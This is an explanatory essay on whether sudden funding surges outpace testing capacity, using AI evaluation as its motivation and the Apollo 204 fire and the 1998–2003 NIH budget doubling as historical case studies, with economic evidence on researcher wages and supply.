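# What sudden funding surges do to the testing and evaluation of AI systems

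## Testing capacity and why money may not buy it quickly

A funding surge is a rise in spending on a technology much faster than its earlier trend, over a few years or less. The United States had one in the 1960s, when it set out to land people on the Moon, and later had others in medical research, biodefence laboratories, missile defence and Covid-19 vaccines. Governments and investors are now driving another in artificial intelligence (AI). The money goes mainly to designing and building systems, but people also have to check whether those systems work and are safe. Testing capacity is the amount of competent checking they can do in a given period. It is limited by qualified staff, test methods, facilities and access to the systems. If these grow more slowly than the money, each new system may get less checking than earlier systems got, even in years of record spending.

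### What checking consists of

The words for this work overlap in everyday speech. A new braking system for trains can serve to keep them apart.

Testing is measurement. For example, an engineer brakes a train from 100 kilometres an hour on a wet track and records the stopping distance. Evaluation adds a judgement, such as that the distance is short enough for the line the train will run on. People who work on AI usually use "evaluation" to mean both a structured test of what a system can do or how it behaves and a conclusion drawn from the result. Quality control happens during manufacture, where inspectors check the brake discs and send back the cracked ones. Safety assurance is the evidence and argument that the train is safe enough to carry passengers. It relies on test results, inspection records and an account of what happens when a part fails.

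The stage of the work also matters. Developmental testing examines parts and prototypes while the design can still change. Operational testing tries the finished system in realistic conditions, which for the train means an ordinary driver, a full load and ice on the rails. Some programmes produce or field a system while engineers are still designing and testing it, a practice called concurrency. The danger is that a defect found late is already in every unit delivered.

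Developers usually do much of the testing themselves because they know the system best and can repair what they find. But they have a stake in the release date, and they tend to look for the failures they had in mind when designing the system. An independent tester reports to someone else, gains nothing from a favourable result, and makes different guesses about what could go wrong. However, outsiders need time to learn the system, and they need either the developer's permission or a legal right to examine it.

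The US Department of Defense has a version of this separation. Its office for research and engineering issued the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The rules for operational testing of the same kind of system, in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), come from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees weapons testing independently of the programmes that buy the weapons.

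### Why an AI model is harder to test than a machine

An ordinary machine has a written specification and a fixed design, and it follows known physics. Engineers who measure a brake at 60, 100 and 140 kilometres an hour can work out how it will behave at 120, because they know how friction and heat vary with speed. Without that knowledge, they would need an impractical number of trials, since ten conditions with three settings each make 59,049 combinations.

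Testers lose much of this help with machine-learning systems, which learn patterns from data instead of following rules that programmers wrote. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* explains why. A small change in the input can produce a chaotic change in the output. Testers have no underlying theory for predicting performance between or beyond their test points. Developers also keep changing the system, so there may be no fixed version to test. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds that "black box" components, whose inner workings testers cannot read, leave performance unknown in any untested scenario. A general-purpose language model is harder still to test in one respect, because people can type anything into it and no specification lists everything it should and should not do in reply.

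The testing workload for a brake depends on the number of designs, but for an AI model it also depends on the number of versions and uses. A company that releases six versions of one model in a year has, in principle, six systems to test. Some of the methods are also missing. The Department of Defense describes the tools for assessing such systems as still emerging. It wants testing to continue after a system enters service and to rely more on simulation, but warns that a wider scope may raise costs and lengthen schedules. Methods borrowed from industry help to a degree. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, observe that commercial developers have built up test methods for driverless cars, chatbots and recommendation engines along with the products, but that military systems are more complex and more consequential. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center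 for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, likewise treats establishing rigorous methods as urgent. Funding can pay people to look for these methods, but it cannot guarantee that they will find them by the end of the financial year.

### How a gap can open

The simplest cause of a testing gap is work growing faster than the number of trained staff. A funding surge can also shrink that staff, because builders need many of the same skills as testers and can use new money to hire testers away. The test office then recruits replacements, and only its remaining experienced testers can train them. A hiring drive can therefore reduce the amount of testing for some months.

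A test range or secure laboratory needs a site, a design, permits, construction and a crew that knows how to run it, and extra money speeds up some of these steps more than others. Tight deadlines also limit testing because they leave less time for each test, even when the number of testers stays the same. A team that needs twelve weeks for a trial and gets four will drop conditions, repeat fewer runs, or deliver its findings after the decision to release.

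A made-up example shows how large these effects can be. Suppose the number of systems to test triples in two years. Let *g* be the yearly growth of testing staff, *p* the output per tester relative to the start, and *W* the multiple by which the work has grown. Testing hours per system after two years, as a share of the starting level, are then *p* × (1 + *g*)² ÷ *W*.

| Illustrative case, with work at three times its starting level | Testing capacity (start = 1) | Hours per system (start = 100%) |
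|---|---|---|
| Staff grow 30% a year | 1.69 | 56% |
| Departures cut staff growth to 20% a year | 1.44 | 48% |
| Staff grow 30% a year and automation doubles output per tester | 3.38 | 113% |
| Staff grow 20% a year and automation doubles output per tester | 2.88 | 96% |

For the automated cases, the hours are what the same testing would have taken by the old methods.

Growth of 30% a year is fast for any organisation that has to train its people, yet after two years it still leaves each system with little more than half the testing hours it used to get. To keep up by hiring alone, the office would have to grow by 73% a year. The first row also overstates capacity, because it counts a newcomer as a full tester. An office that starts with 100 people has 169 after two years, of whom 39 joined in the last year. If each of the 39 does half a normal workload and takes up a fifth of an experienced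 colleague's time, the office does the work of about 142 people. Hours per system then fall from 56% to 47% of their original level, as large a drop as the departures cause.

Automation is the only change in the table that closes the gap, and AI companies now automate part of the testing of their models. Software can run a million trials overnight, but automation is limited by the evaluation that remains, because somebody has to decide whether they were the right trials and what the results mean. If a tester spends half the day measuring and half judging, making measurement instant only doubles the tester's output. The last two rows of the table therefore depend on strong assumptions.

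### What happens to pay

Economists have measured one part of this process, the effect on scientists' and engineers' pay when a government suddenly wants more of them. The starting point is an identity that Paul Romer used to criticise American innovation policy in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand* (2001). If we ignore equipment, spending on research equals the number of researchers multiplied by their average pay. So when spending rises, the number of researchers must rise, or their pay, or both. If the number cannot change, the whole increase goes into pay and no additional research gets done.

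The best-known estimate of how much of a funding increase goes into pay comes from Austan Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), which compared government spending on research and development (R&D) with the wages of scientific staff in the Current Population Survey, the US government's regular survey of households. According to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), his analysis covered 1968 to 1994. Federal R&D spending rose by 11% as a share of the economy between 1980 and 1984, during a US military buildup. Goolsbee estimated, as Romer reports, that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. If the whole budget had gone on salaries and everyone's pay had risen as much as the physicists' did, 11% more money would have paid for only about 4.5% more people.

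Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research spending achieves may be 30 to 50% too high, because they count higher pay as if it were more research. The differences between engineering fields support the view that defence money raised pay. According to Forbes ASAP, pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, but not for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence. A general rise in engineers' pay would have reached both groups.

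The more important finding for testing is that employers who received none of the money also had to pay the higher wages, and so could afford less research of their own. A test office whose budget stays flat during a surge is in the same position. If it employs physicists and their pay rises by 6.2%, its old budget pays for about 6% fewer of them. If a public pay scale forbids it to match the new wages, it loses staff and leaves part of its budget unspent. This is an inference from Goolsbee's result, since the study covered scientific staff in general rather than testers specifically. The increase in the early 1980s was also small compared with a surge in which the work triples, and the estimates should not be extended that far.

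Later studies mostly find a smaller effect on pay. *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited* (Wolff and Reinthaler, 2008) compared rich countries and found that research subsidies raised business spending on research by roughly 20% more than they raised research employment. If employment rose by 10%, spending rose by about 12%, so most of the extra money went to employing more people. *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?* (Lokshin and Mohnen, 2013) studied a Dutch tax scheme that pays part of researchers' wages, and estimated that a 10% increase in the subsidised share raised pay by 2% in the short run and 2.4% in the long run.

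The strongest opposing evidence comes from *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019), which followed 26 industries over 23 years in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, along with a large sample of French firms. More government research money for an industry was correlated with a substantial rise in its number of research workers and a smaller rise in their pay. When the economists tried to isolate the causal effect, most of the estimates for jobs and pay became too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. They suggest that research workers may have moved in from other industries or from abroad. That would reconcile much of their result with Goolsbee's, because one industry can recruit people far more quickly than a whole country can train them. It also means that testing could lose staff, since a company building something in a hurry can recruit from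 the test office.

A country is slow to produce engineers because they take years to train. Kuehn and Salzman, writing on the American engineering workforce, note that the course of study is long and tightly prescribed, so supply lags behind demand, and that firms cannot easily find substitutes, so pay can jump in the meantime. Students then enrol because pay is high, graduate together some years later, and may arrive after the demand has passed. Economists call this a cobweb cycle. They disagree about how well students respond to demand. Romer thought that universities barely reacted to the market, and pointed out that as many Americans took first degrees in engineering in 1995 as in 1981. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that enrolment is "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects. The dispute hardly matters for a surge of two or three years, since even a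 student who enrols at once will still be studying when it ends.

Immigration is a quicker way to add engineers. According to an appendix to a National Academies report, the expansion of skilled-worker visas in 1990 made it possible to change the number of engineers in the United States within a year. Military testing can make less use of this route. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) pointed out in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* that the National Security Agency and various defence laboratories and contractors hire only US citizens for critical research.

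### The case that a surge improves testing

A funding surge might instead pay for more and better testing than a poor programme could afford. Testing has large fixed costs. A programme with a small budget may have no test range, simulator or full-time testers, while a rich one can pay for all three and use them for every later system. Moretti and colleagues suggest that fixed costs of this kind, such as laboratories that serve both public and private projects, are one reason government research money might attract private money instead of displacing it. They found that a 10% increase in government-funded research in an industry led to 5 or 6% more privately funded research.

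Not every input depends on years of training. Computers and instruments are easier to buy in quantity than experts, and they matter more in testing that is largely automated. Public research funding also has a good long-run record. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied all the significant changes in the research budgets of five large US agencies since the Second World War and estimated returns of 140 to 210% on non-defence research.

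None of this contradicts the capacity model, in which the outcome depends on whether testing capacity grows faster than the number of systems to test. If a programme hires testers before it hires builders, or automates testing well, testing hours per system go up. The evidence for a benefit also comes mostly from the long run, while the worry about testing concerns the first few years, for which Freeman and Van Reenen are a better guide. They concluded that one-time surges carry "sizable adjustment costs" and recommended smooth growth towards a fixed ratio of research spending to national income. One of their examples is peer review, which, like testing, is a form of checking: scientists judge one another's proposals. The workload grows when an agency offers more grants, because researchers send in more proposals. It can grow again when the agency cuts back, because each researcher then submits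 several proposals to improve the chance of winning one grant.

### Five questions, and how to tell money from deadlines

Since theory allows either outcome, only the history of particular surges can settle what tends to happen. Five questions make those histories comparable.

1. How fast did the money rise, compared with the trend before?
2. Who had to do the checking, and did they answer to the builders or to someone else?
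3. What happened to the number of checkers, and to the time they had for each system?
4. Which defects got through, and which check should have caught them?
5. What did the people in charge change afterwards?

The third question has to be about hours per system as well as headcount, since a test office can grow every year and still fall behind. The fourth should be about the share of systems that went into use with a defect that an adequate test would have revealed. Counting failures or defects alone would mislead, because a programme that builds three times as many systems will have more failures even if its testing is as good as before, and a programme that hires more testers will find more defects. The answer to the fifth question is a clue to what insiders believed. If they hired more testers after a failure, they probably thought they had been short of people, and if they moved the launch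 date, they probably blamed the schedule.

It is hard to tell whether a funding surge caused a later failure, because a war, an epidemic or a race with a rival tends to bring money, a deadline and looser rules within the same few months, and any of them could be the cause. Economists who study research spending have the same problem. Moretti and colleagues dealt with it by predicting each industry's defence research money from the national total and the industry's fixed share of it. Wars and changes of government drive the national total, so this method let them exclude increases caused by an industry's own prospects. A handful of historical cases doesn't permit anything so exact, but each possible cause does leave different evidence.

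If a deadline caused the failure, the records should show enough qualified testers but too few weeks, and the same failure would have been likely on the old budget. If an exemption caused it, they should show that nobody was obliged to run the test, in which case more testers would have made no difference. If a deliberate cut caused it, they should show a decision to reduce testing staff while money for building went up. Blaming the surge itself would take evidence that workload or the rate of departures rose after the money came, that the rules and schedule stayed roughly the same, and that the defect got past a check that was still compulsory but that overstretched or inexperienced people did badly or not at all. A comparison makes the case much stronger, for example with a programme that had the same deadline but no surge, or with a later period in which staffing caught up, the deadlines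 stayed, and fewer defects escaped. Sometimes the causes can't be separated, because a tight schedule does the most damage where testers are already scarce, and the failure then results from both the schedule and the shortage.

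## The Apollo programme, 1961 to 1968

On 25 May 1961 President John F. Kennedy called on the United States to land an American on the Moon before the end of the decade. NASA, the civilian space agency, got a funding surge and a deadline at the same time. On 27 January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts in an Apollo spacecraft during a test on the launch pad. NASA and the Senate investigated. Their findings, and a critical 1965 review of the main contractor, show how defects got through a well-funded programme.

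### Budget and staff

NASA's budget was already rising when Kennedy spoke. It almost doubled in fiscal 1962, the first to begin after the speech, and doubled again in fiscal 1963. The figures below come from the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President* and are not adjusted for inflation.

| Fiscal year | NASA budget ($ million) | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 964 | +84% |
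| 1962 | 1,825 | +89% |
| 1963 | 3,673 | +101% |
| 1964 | 5,100 | +39% |
| 1965 | 5,250 | +3% |
| 1966 | 5,175 | −1% |
| 1967 | 4,966 | −4% |
| 1968 | 4,587 | −8% |

Apollo's own funding rose much faster, from $1 million in fiscal 1961, all of it for studies, to $617 million in fiscal 1963, according to the funding table in *Appendix H*.

NASA's staff grew less than fourfold, from 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966, according to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, while the contractor workforce it supervised on the programme grew about tenfold, from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. NASA's budget per employee rose from about $52,000 in 1960 to about $144,000 in 1966. These figures count everyone from scientists to clerks, so they are only a rough guide to how many people could check a contractor's work.

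Supervising contractors was also a new job for much of the agency. NASA's predecessor had done most of its research itself, but by fiscal 1962 NASA was spending 90% of its money on outside goods and services. Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt (1976), in *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968*, write that the switch caused "a serious overload in administration". NASA had already decided in 1960 that its centres should keep enough expertise to write specifications and make sure that contractors' parts were reliable.

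### Who inspected the spacecraft

North American Aviation, a Californian aircraft company, built the command module, the cabin in which the astronauts travelled. It also built the service module behind it and the S-II, the second stage of the Saturn V rocket. The company won the spacecraft and S-II contracts within two months of each other.

North American's managers described the company's inspection system at a Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences hearing in May (*Apollo Accident*, 1967). The company's inspectors checked the work first, at points planned in advance, and NASA's inspectors checked it again. NASA had quality staff at its headquarters, each of its centres and each major manufacturer's plant. It also formally reviewed the design and the finished spacecraft. At the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, contractors' engineers and technicians prepared the spacecraft,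 and a NASA official directed the tests.

Levine (2001), an engineer who joined Apollo's reliability and quality office in Houston in July 1962, recalled that the space centre did not exist yet and that staff worked in rented buildings around the city. NASA had hired General Electric that February to help with reliability, quality and spacecraft test equipment. Field staff resisted the idea of a contractor telling them how to assemble their vehicles, but according to *Chariots for Apollo* nobody objected to the help with quality, because the centres wanted as much of it as they could get.

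General Electric did not set up a group to track defect reports until February 1966. The group had a supervisor, nine engineers and two clerks, who read the reports on three contractors' equipment every day but did not inspect any hardware. All the checkers answered either to a company building the spacecraft or to NASA, which had promised to fly it by 1970.

### The Phillips review

By late 1965 the budget had levelled off and North American was far behind schedule. Major General Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo programme, took a team to the company from 22 November to 6 December to find out why. The first spacecraft meant to carry a crew was more than a year late, although NASA had revised the schedule several times and cancelled seven spacecraft to ease it. The company's estimate for ten S-II stages had more than tripled.

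Phillips (1965), in the *Phillips Report*, put most of the blame on management. The managers of the two programmes directly controlled less than half of the labour. Engineers issued drawings late, incomplete or wrong, so the factory worked from instructions that kept changing. Inspectors rejected much of the factory's work, and it shipped hardware that still needed thousands of hours of work. NASA's inspectors found many defects that North American's inspectors had missed. The S-II missed its test dates even after the tests had been cut back, and Phillips doubted that fully qualified spacecraft would be ready for the Moon landing.

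Phillips thought North American had too many people and could do the work better with fewer. This complicates the idea that a surge creates more work than the staff can handle. The company had hired very fast, but its managers could not organise the people they had. J. L. Atwood, its president, later told the Senate committee that a rapid build-up of manpower and changing mission requirements had both made the workforce harder to use well. Atwood had an interest in describing the trouble as growing pains, but his account fits what Phillips had found.

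The company gave programme managers more authority, appointed new chief engineers and a new head of quality, and posted quality engineers in the manufacturing and test departments. It also divided the work into packages, each with its own budget and schedule. Staff in the division fell from 34,300 in April 1966 to 26,300 in May 1967, as the early phases of the work ended and the company reorganised. The company said its workforce had become about 10% more effective. Phillips's team returned in April 1966 and found progress satisfactory.

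The review was the programme's sharpest internal warning about quality, but before the fire it did not reach the people who could have changed the budget or the deadline. Congress learned of it only afterwards, and James Webb, the head of NASA, was apparently unaware of the written report.

### The fire

The spacecraft that burned, number 012, was on North American's production line in California during Phillips's visit. NASA certified it as flightworthy and received it in Florida in August 1966. According to NASA's official investigation, the *Report of the Apollo 204 Review Board*, 113 significant engineering orders were outstanding on delivery, and engineers issued another 623 afterwards. Nobody knew how many items of work were open when the spacecraft left the factory.

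On 27 January 1967 Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were in the cabin for a "plugs-out" test, a launch rehearsal with the rocket unfuelled and the spacecraft on simulated internal power. The cabin held pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above normal air pressure. At 6:31 p.m. the crew reported a fire. The cabin burst about 15 seconds later, and the atmosphere inside was lethal about ten seconds after that. The hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut. Workers on the pad needed about five minutes to open it.

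Investigators removed more than 1,000 items from the wreck and burned a full-scale mock-up, in which the fire took almost the same course. They never found the source of ignition for certain, but the most likely one was an electric arc from damaged wiring near the floor on the left-hand side. The board blamed the disaster on a combination of conditions: a sealed cabin full of oxygen, a lot of combustible material, vulnerable wiring, pipes carrying a corrosive and combustible coolant, and poor provision for escape and rescue.

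It also found deficiencies in the wiring's design, manufacture, installation and quality control. Coolant had leaked repeatedly from soldered joints, and somebody had left a wrench socket in the cabin. Nobody had vibration-tested a complete spacecraft. North American accepted most of this, but objected to calling the leaks "chronic" and doubted that the vibration test was worth its high cost.

The test was badly prepared. Staff received 209 pages of revised instructions the evening before, and four more pages two hours after the test began. The board concluded that the revisions had not contributed to the accident, but that they had come too late for staff to learn the procedure.

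The more serious failure was that nobody had classed the test as hazardous, though the board later called its conditions "extremely hazardous". NASA's criteria covered dangers such as fuelled rockets, explosives and high-pressure tanks, but not a cabin full of pure oxygen. Dale Myers, who managed the spacecraft programme at North American, told the Senate committee that 54 of the 104 tests planned for the spacecraft counted as hazardous under these criteria. The plugs-out test did not, so no fire or medical team was standing by. The astronauts had asked to practise their emergency escape during this test because the next rehearsal would use a fuelled rocket and was classed as hazardous.

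### Growth, the deadline and the design

NASA was not short of money when the fire happened. Its budget had peaked less than two years earlier, and Phillips had found that the contractor had too many people. NASA also knew about the risk of fire. It had commissioned a study of fire and blast hazards in spacecraft cabins in 1964, and there had been other serious oxygen fires. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) blamed overconfidence. The earlier Mercury and Gemini spacecraft had flown safely with pure oxygen, and spacecraft 012 had spent more than six hours in oxygen above normal air pressure without a fire.

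The funding surge is hard to blame for the gap in the hazard rules, because more inspectors applying the same criteria would have classified the test the same way. The danger also existed outside fast-growing programmes. A fire in an Air Force chamber filled with pure oxygen killed two airmen within days of the Apollo accident.

NASA chose the pure oxygen and the hatch after weighing competing risks. Earlier spacecraft had used pure oxygen, and a mixture of gases would have needed control equipment that engineers had not fully developed. Mercury and Gemini had quick-opening hatches, but NASA feared that one might open by accident in space. However, both choices rested on NASA's assumption that it had removed every source of ignition, which was also why it left out a fire-extinguishing system. The crew's safety therefore depended on flawless wiring throughout the spacecraft, which Myers put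 at 20 miles.

For this reason, the evidence on workmanship matters even though no one could trace the spark. Inspection of the wiring was compulsory, but bad wiring still got through. The company also required a monitor to log every tool taken into or out of the spacecraft. When it investigated the wrench socket, it found that staff had not fully followed this rule, and it could not tell who had left the socket there or when. The socket did not cause the fire, but it shows that a compulsory check failed. Overstretched staff or weak supervision could explain the failure. The company's staff figures cannot show which it was, because they do not count inspectors separately.

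An inspection after the fire suggests that the standards were also at fault. When Spacecraft 017 arrived in Florida, inspectors recorded about 74 defects. NASA and North American then replaced loosely worded criteria with measurable ones. For example, the ties on a two-inch bundle of wires now had to be four inches apart, give or take half an inch. The number of defect reports rose to about 1,300. Myers pointed out that inspectors had gone in before technicians had finished their work, and that many of the reported defects did not affect whether the spacecraft could fly. But he accepted that some would have endangered the flight if later checks had missed them too. The old inspections had missed real faults partly because inspectors had no exact standard to apply, and hiring more inspectors would not have fixed that.

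The deadline also played a part. The programme relied on concurrency, as US missile defence did after 2002. Webb told the Senate committee that some of the knowledge behind the safer redesign had existed before the fire, but that NASA "could not incorporate" its implications "without major change in the whole schedule". His example was the removal of combustible material, which the committee considered the most important improvement after the accident. NASA had the money to remove this material before the fire but did not do so because of the schedule.

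There is still dispute over how much the faults Phillips described contributed to the accident. NASA's witnesses testified that his findings had nothing to do with it. Two senators, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, replied that nobody had identified the source of ignition, that the spacecraft had been on the production line during his review, and that some of his conclusions resembled the board's. They did not claim a causal link, and the evidence does not firmly support one. Rapid growth plausibly contributed to the poor wiring and weak inspection, and so made a spark more likely. But a spark could kill the three men because of the oxygen, the combustible material, the hatch and the hazard rules, none of which resulted from a shortage of inspectors.

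### The reforms and the later flights

NASA now classed every test in pure oxygen as hazardous and required rescue equipment on the pad and emergency training for test crews. It set up an Office of Flight Safety, independent of the flight programme, to review design, manufacture and testing. Congress ordered NASA to appoint an outside safety panel. NASA also promised not to fly a crew until the astronauts were satisfied with the spacecraft, which in effect gave them a veto.

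North American added compulsory wiring inspections and put its own inspectors in its suppliers' plants. Each spacecraft got a manager and a team who stayed with it from the factory to the launch pad. The redesigned spacecraft had metal covers over its wiring, far less combustible material and a hatch that opened outwards in under five seconds. NASA kept pure oxygen for flight, at a much lower pressure, but modified the cabin so it could use air on the ground. It also planned the full-scale fire tests and the vibration test the board had asked for.

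The Senate committee expected the first crewed flight to be 17 or 18 months late. It took place in October 1968, about 20 months after the original date. NASA's estimate of Apollo's total cost rose about 2%, from $22.718 billion to $23.190 billion, mostly because a longer programme costs more to run. NASA made these changes while its budget was falling. The scarce resources were time and people whose job was to insist on using it.

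Spacecraft 017 flew successfully without a crew in late 1967. *Managing the Moon Program* recounts the first landing in July 1969, within Kennedy's deadline, and the sixth and last in December 1972. No astronaut died on any of Apollo's eleven crewed flights. Apollo 13 had to abandon its landing in April 1970 when an oxygen tank burst because of a fault that ground checks had missed.

This is a good record, but eleven flights are too few to prove that the reforms worked. If each flight had carried a 5% risk of killing its crew, the chance of eleven flights without a death would still have been 57%. NASA also changed the materials, the hatch, the inspections, the lines of authority and the schedule at once, so we cannot tell from the flights how much of the improvement came from better checking.

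## The doubling of the US medical research budget, 1998 to 2003

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is a US agency and the world's largest public funder of medical research. Congress doubled its budget between 1998 and 2003 and then almost froze it. Unlike Apollo's funding surge, this one had no deadline. NIH decides which research to fund mainly by peer review, which it kept compulsory throughout. The doubling is therefore a fairly clean case of how money alone affects a system of checking, and of what happens when the money stops growing.

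### How NIH judges proposals

NIH consists of institutes and centres, most of them devoted to a disease, an organ or a field. A panel of outside scientists, called a study section, rates the scientific merit of each grant proposal. According to NIH's *2007-2008 Peer Review Self-Study* (2008), panel members at that time gave scores from 1.0, the best, to 5.0, and staff multiplied the average by 100. Because some panels were more generous than others, staff then ranked most proposals against those the same panel had recently seen. Panels did not score about half of the standard proposals, which they judged uncompetitive. An advisory council then considered the results and the institute's needs, and the institute's director decided which proposals to fund.

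A study section judges a plan, whereas the Apollo inspectors judged hardware. It can approve a weak project or reject a good one. The second mistake is very hard to detect because the rejected project may never happen.

President Eisenhower raised the concern in 1959 that funding would grow faster than peer review could handle, according to *The history and political economy of NIH peer review* (Sampat, 2023). In 1961 a congressional report found that the advisory councils approved whatever the review panels recommended, because they had too many applications to examine in detail. A committee advising the Senate had concluded a year earlier that the quality of review had, if anything, improved, though it also wanted more panels. Just after the Second World War, 21 panels handled about 800 applications a year, or 38 each. More than 250 panels now handle nearly 60,000 a year, or about 240 each.

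### The rise and the freeze

NIH's budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, or roughly 15% a year. Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen, the economists who warned about one-time surges, calculate in *Be Careful What You Wish For* (2008) that the rise was 66% after adjusting for the growing cost of medical research. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* reports that the size and speed of the increase surprised the scientists who benefited.

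Growth then dropped to 3.2% in 2004 and 2.0% in 2005, and in 2006 the budget shrank for the first time since 1970, according to Gomez Diaz's 2012 master's thesis, *Unintended Effects of Changes in NIH Appropriations*. By 2013 the budget was $29.3 billion, which was $2.1 billion more than in 2003 but worth 21.7% less after inflation, according to *Physician-scientists in the United States at 2020*.

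### From more money to more applications

Graduate students and postdocs (researchers with a doctorate who work on temporary contracts) do much of the hands-on work in American laboratories. Laboratory heads hired more of both during the doubling, according to *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, and more money for research assistants typically led to higher enrolment. Universities put up research buildings, expecting future grants to repay the cost, and filled many of them with scientists on "soft money", whose salaries depended on grants. According to *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows*, the number of medical school staff with PhDs rose by 48% between 1993 and 2004, partly before the doubling began, and then fell slightly.

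Students and postdocs need years to become independent scientists, so many of the extra applicants arrived late. Applications to NIH did not rise above their earlier trend until 2002, when the surge was nearly over, and then levelled off at just under 80,000 a year. By then NIH also had less money for new grants, because a typical grant runs for four years and in 2006 it was still paying for those it had awarded in 2003.

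The effect is clearest among scientists seeking their first major research grant. The figures come from NIH's self-study. The last row shows the share of applicants who succeeded, rather than the share of applications.

| Fiscal year | 1998 | 2000 | 2002 | 2004 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-time applicants | 6,171 | 6,752 | 6,868 | 8,155 | 8,183 | 7,758 |
| First-time awards | 1,518 | 1,612 | 1,586 | 1,539 | 1,363 | 1,596 |
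| Share funded | 24.6% | 23.9% | 23.1% | 18.9% | 16.7% | 20.6% |

Newcomers' chances of funding fell by 1.5 percentage points between 1998 and 2002, and by 6.4 points between 2002 and 2006. If NIH had made as many first awards in 2006 as in 2002, it would still have funded only 19.4% of these applicants. The growth in applicants therefore accounts for a little over half of the later fall, and the cut in awards, which resulted from the freeze, accounts for the rest. Many of the extra applicants probably entered the field because of the boom, though some would have applied anyway. The recovery in 2007 was due in large part to a target NIH set for funding newcomers.

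Established scientists reacted to the freeze by applying more often. Freeman and Van Reenen found that NIH cut new awards by 20% between 2003 and 2006, yet submissions kept rising. By 2007 successful applicants were submitting about two proposals for every grant they won. First attempts did especially badly, with their success rate falling from 21% in 1998 to 8% in 2006, according to Science magazine figures cited by Gomez Diaz, Ghaffarzadegan and Larson (2012). An infectious disease specialist told a Senate panel that applications took up about 60% of his working time, up from 30%.

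The freeze also drove people away. Applications for one award that helps young doctors become researchers had grown steadily until 2003, then dropped by a third, according to *NIH research funding and early career physician scientists*. NIH also cut the number of research leaders on its own staff by 9%.

The average age at which scientists won their first major grant was rising long before the doubling. It was 35.2 in 1970, 37.3 in the mid-1980s and 42.9 in 2005. NIH had made roughly 1,500 first-time awards a year since the early 1980s, regardless of its budget, and most of the new money went to established scientists, so the doubling did not help newcomers. *The writing on the wall* puts much of the blame on research institutions, which had been expanding for decades while NIH's budget grew by about 9% a year.

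### What happened to the reviewers

Reviewer headcount at NIH grew faster than the reviewing work. The average reviewer handled almost 12 applications in the mid-1990s, six in 2005 and seven in 2007. NIH had set out to lighten the load, and did so largely by recruiting temporary reviewers, whose number peaked at about 15,000 in 2005.

The drawback was that temporary reviewers sat on a panel only briefly but voted on every proposal it considered while they were there. When NIH asked scientists and the public for comments in 2007, their main concern was a lack of good reviewers, which they blamed on weak incentives for scientists to leave their own research. However, there is little evidence that reviewer quality declined, and the share of reviewers who were associate or full professors stayed high.

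The freeze probably did more damage by making the reviewers' task harder. Panels had typically given as many as two-thirds of their applications a score between 100 and 200. NIH also cites research showing that ratings become no more reliable when a scale has more than seven points, and its own scale had 41. Such scores may be good enough to separate strong proposals from weak ones, but they are much less useful for choosing among strong proposals, which a panel has to do when there is money for fewer than one in five.

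Resubmission results fit this account. Among scientists whose proposals failed at the first attempt in 2006, those who revised a scored proposal won a grant 32.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for those who revised an unscored one. Reviewers seem to have recognised the weak proposals, although reviewers of the revised versions could see the earlier criticism and may have followed it.

The shortage of money also changed how panels chose proposals. NIH let applicants revise a rejected proposal twice, and reviewers came to favour revised versions, consciously or not. The share of major grants going to first submissions fell from about 60% in 2002 to about 30% in 2007. Good projects waited longer for funding, and panels had to read many of them two or three times. NIH worried that reviewers were rewarding applicants for taking their advice and were too lenient with proposals on their last attempt.

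### Whether slower growth would have worked better

Freeman and Van Reenen base their explanation on the accelerator model, which economists use to explain wide swings in business investment. Firms buy most of their new machines while demand is growing and need few once it levels off, even at a high level. Laboratories hire researchers in a similar way. Suppose a laboratory's staff grows in line with its budget and 5% leave each year. When the budget grows by 15%, the laboratory hires 20 people for every 100 it employs. When growth stops, it hires five. Openings fall by three-quarters while the budget is at a record high, just as the people who began training during the boom are looking for jobs.

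Second, they argue that the cost of expanding rises more than in proportion to its speed. In the simplest version, the cost rises with the square of the yearly increase, so spreading the same increase over ten years instead of five halves the total cost. They recommend steady growth and a reserve to support researchers when spending levels off. They say the data are consistent with the idea that a slower rise would have produced more science, but they do not claim to have shown this.

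Gomez Diaz and colleagues tried to test this with a computer simulation made up of feedback loops, which they fitted to figures for 1970 to 2012. For example, when the success rate falls, each scientist submits more applications, which lowers the rate further. Fiercer competition also makes each application take longer to write, which leaves less time for research. The model divides researchers into young and established, and takes the doubling as an external input. It also tracks political support, which rises when discoveries fall short of what people want and falls when the budget rises.

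They then ran the model without the doubling. The budget grew by about 8% a year and overtook the main simulation's budget shortly after 2009. Success rates were higher for most of the period, and scientists did about as many hours of research for less money because they spent less time on applications. In a second experiment, they kept the doubling but had each grant support half as many students. Success rates improved a little, but this version produced the least research for the money. In a third, NIH saved part of the extra money and increased the number of grants steadily, which kept success rates fairly stable and research growing. In reality, though, NIH must by law spend nearly all its money in the year it receives it.

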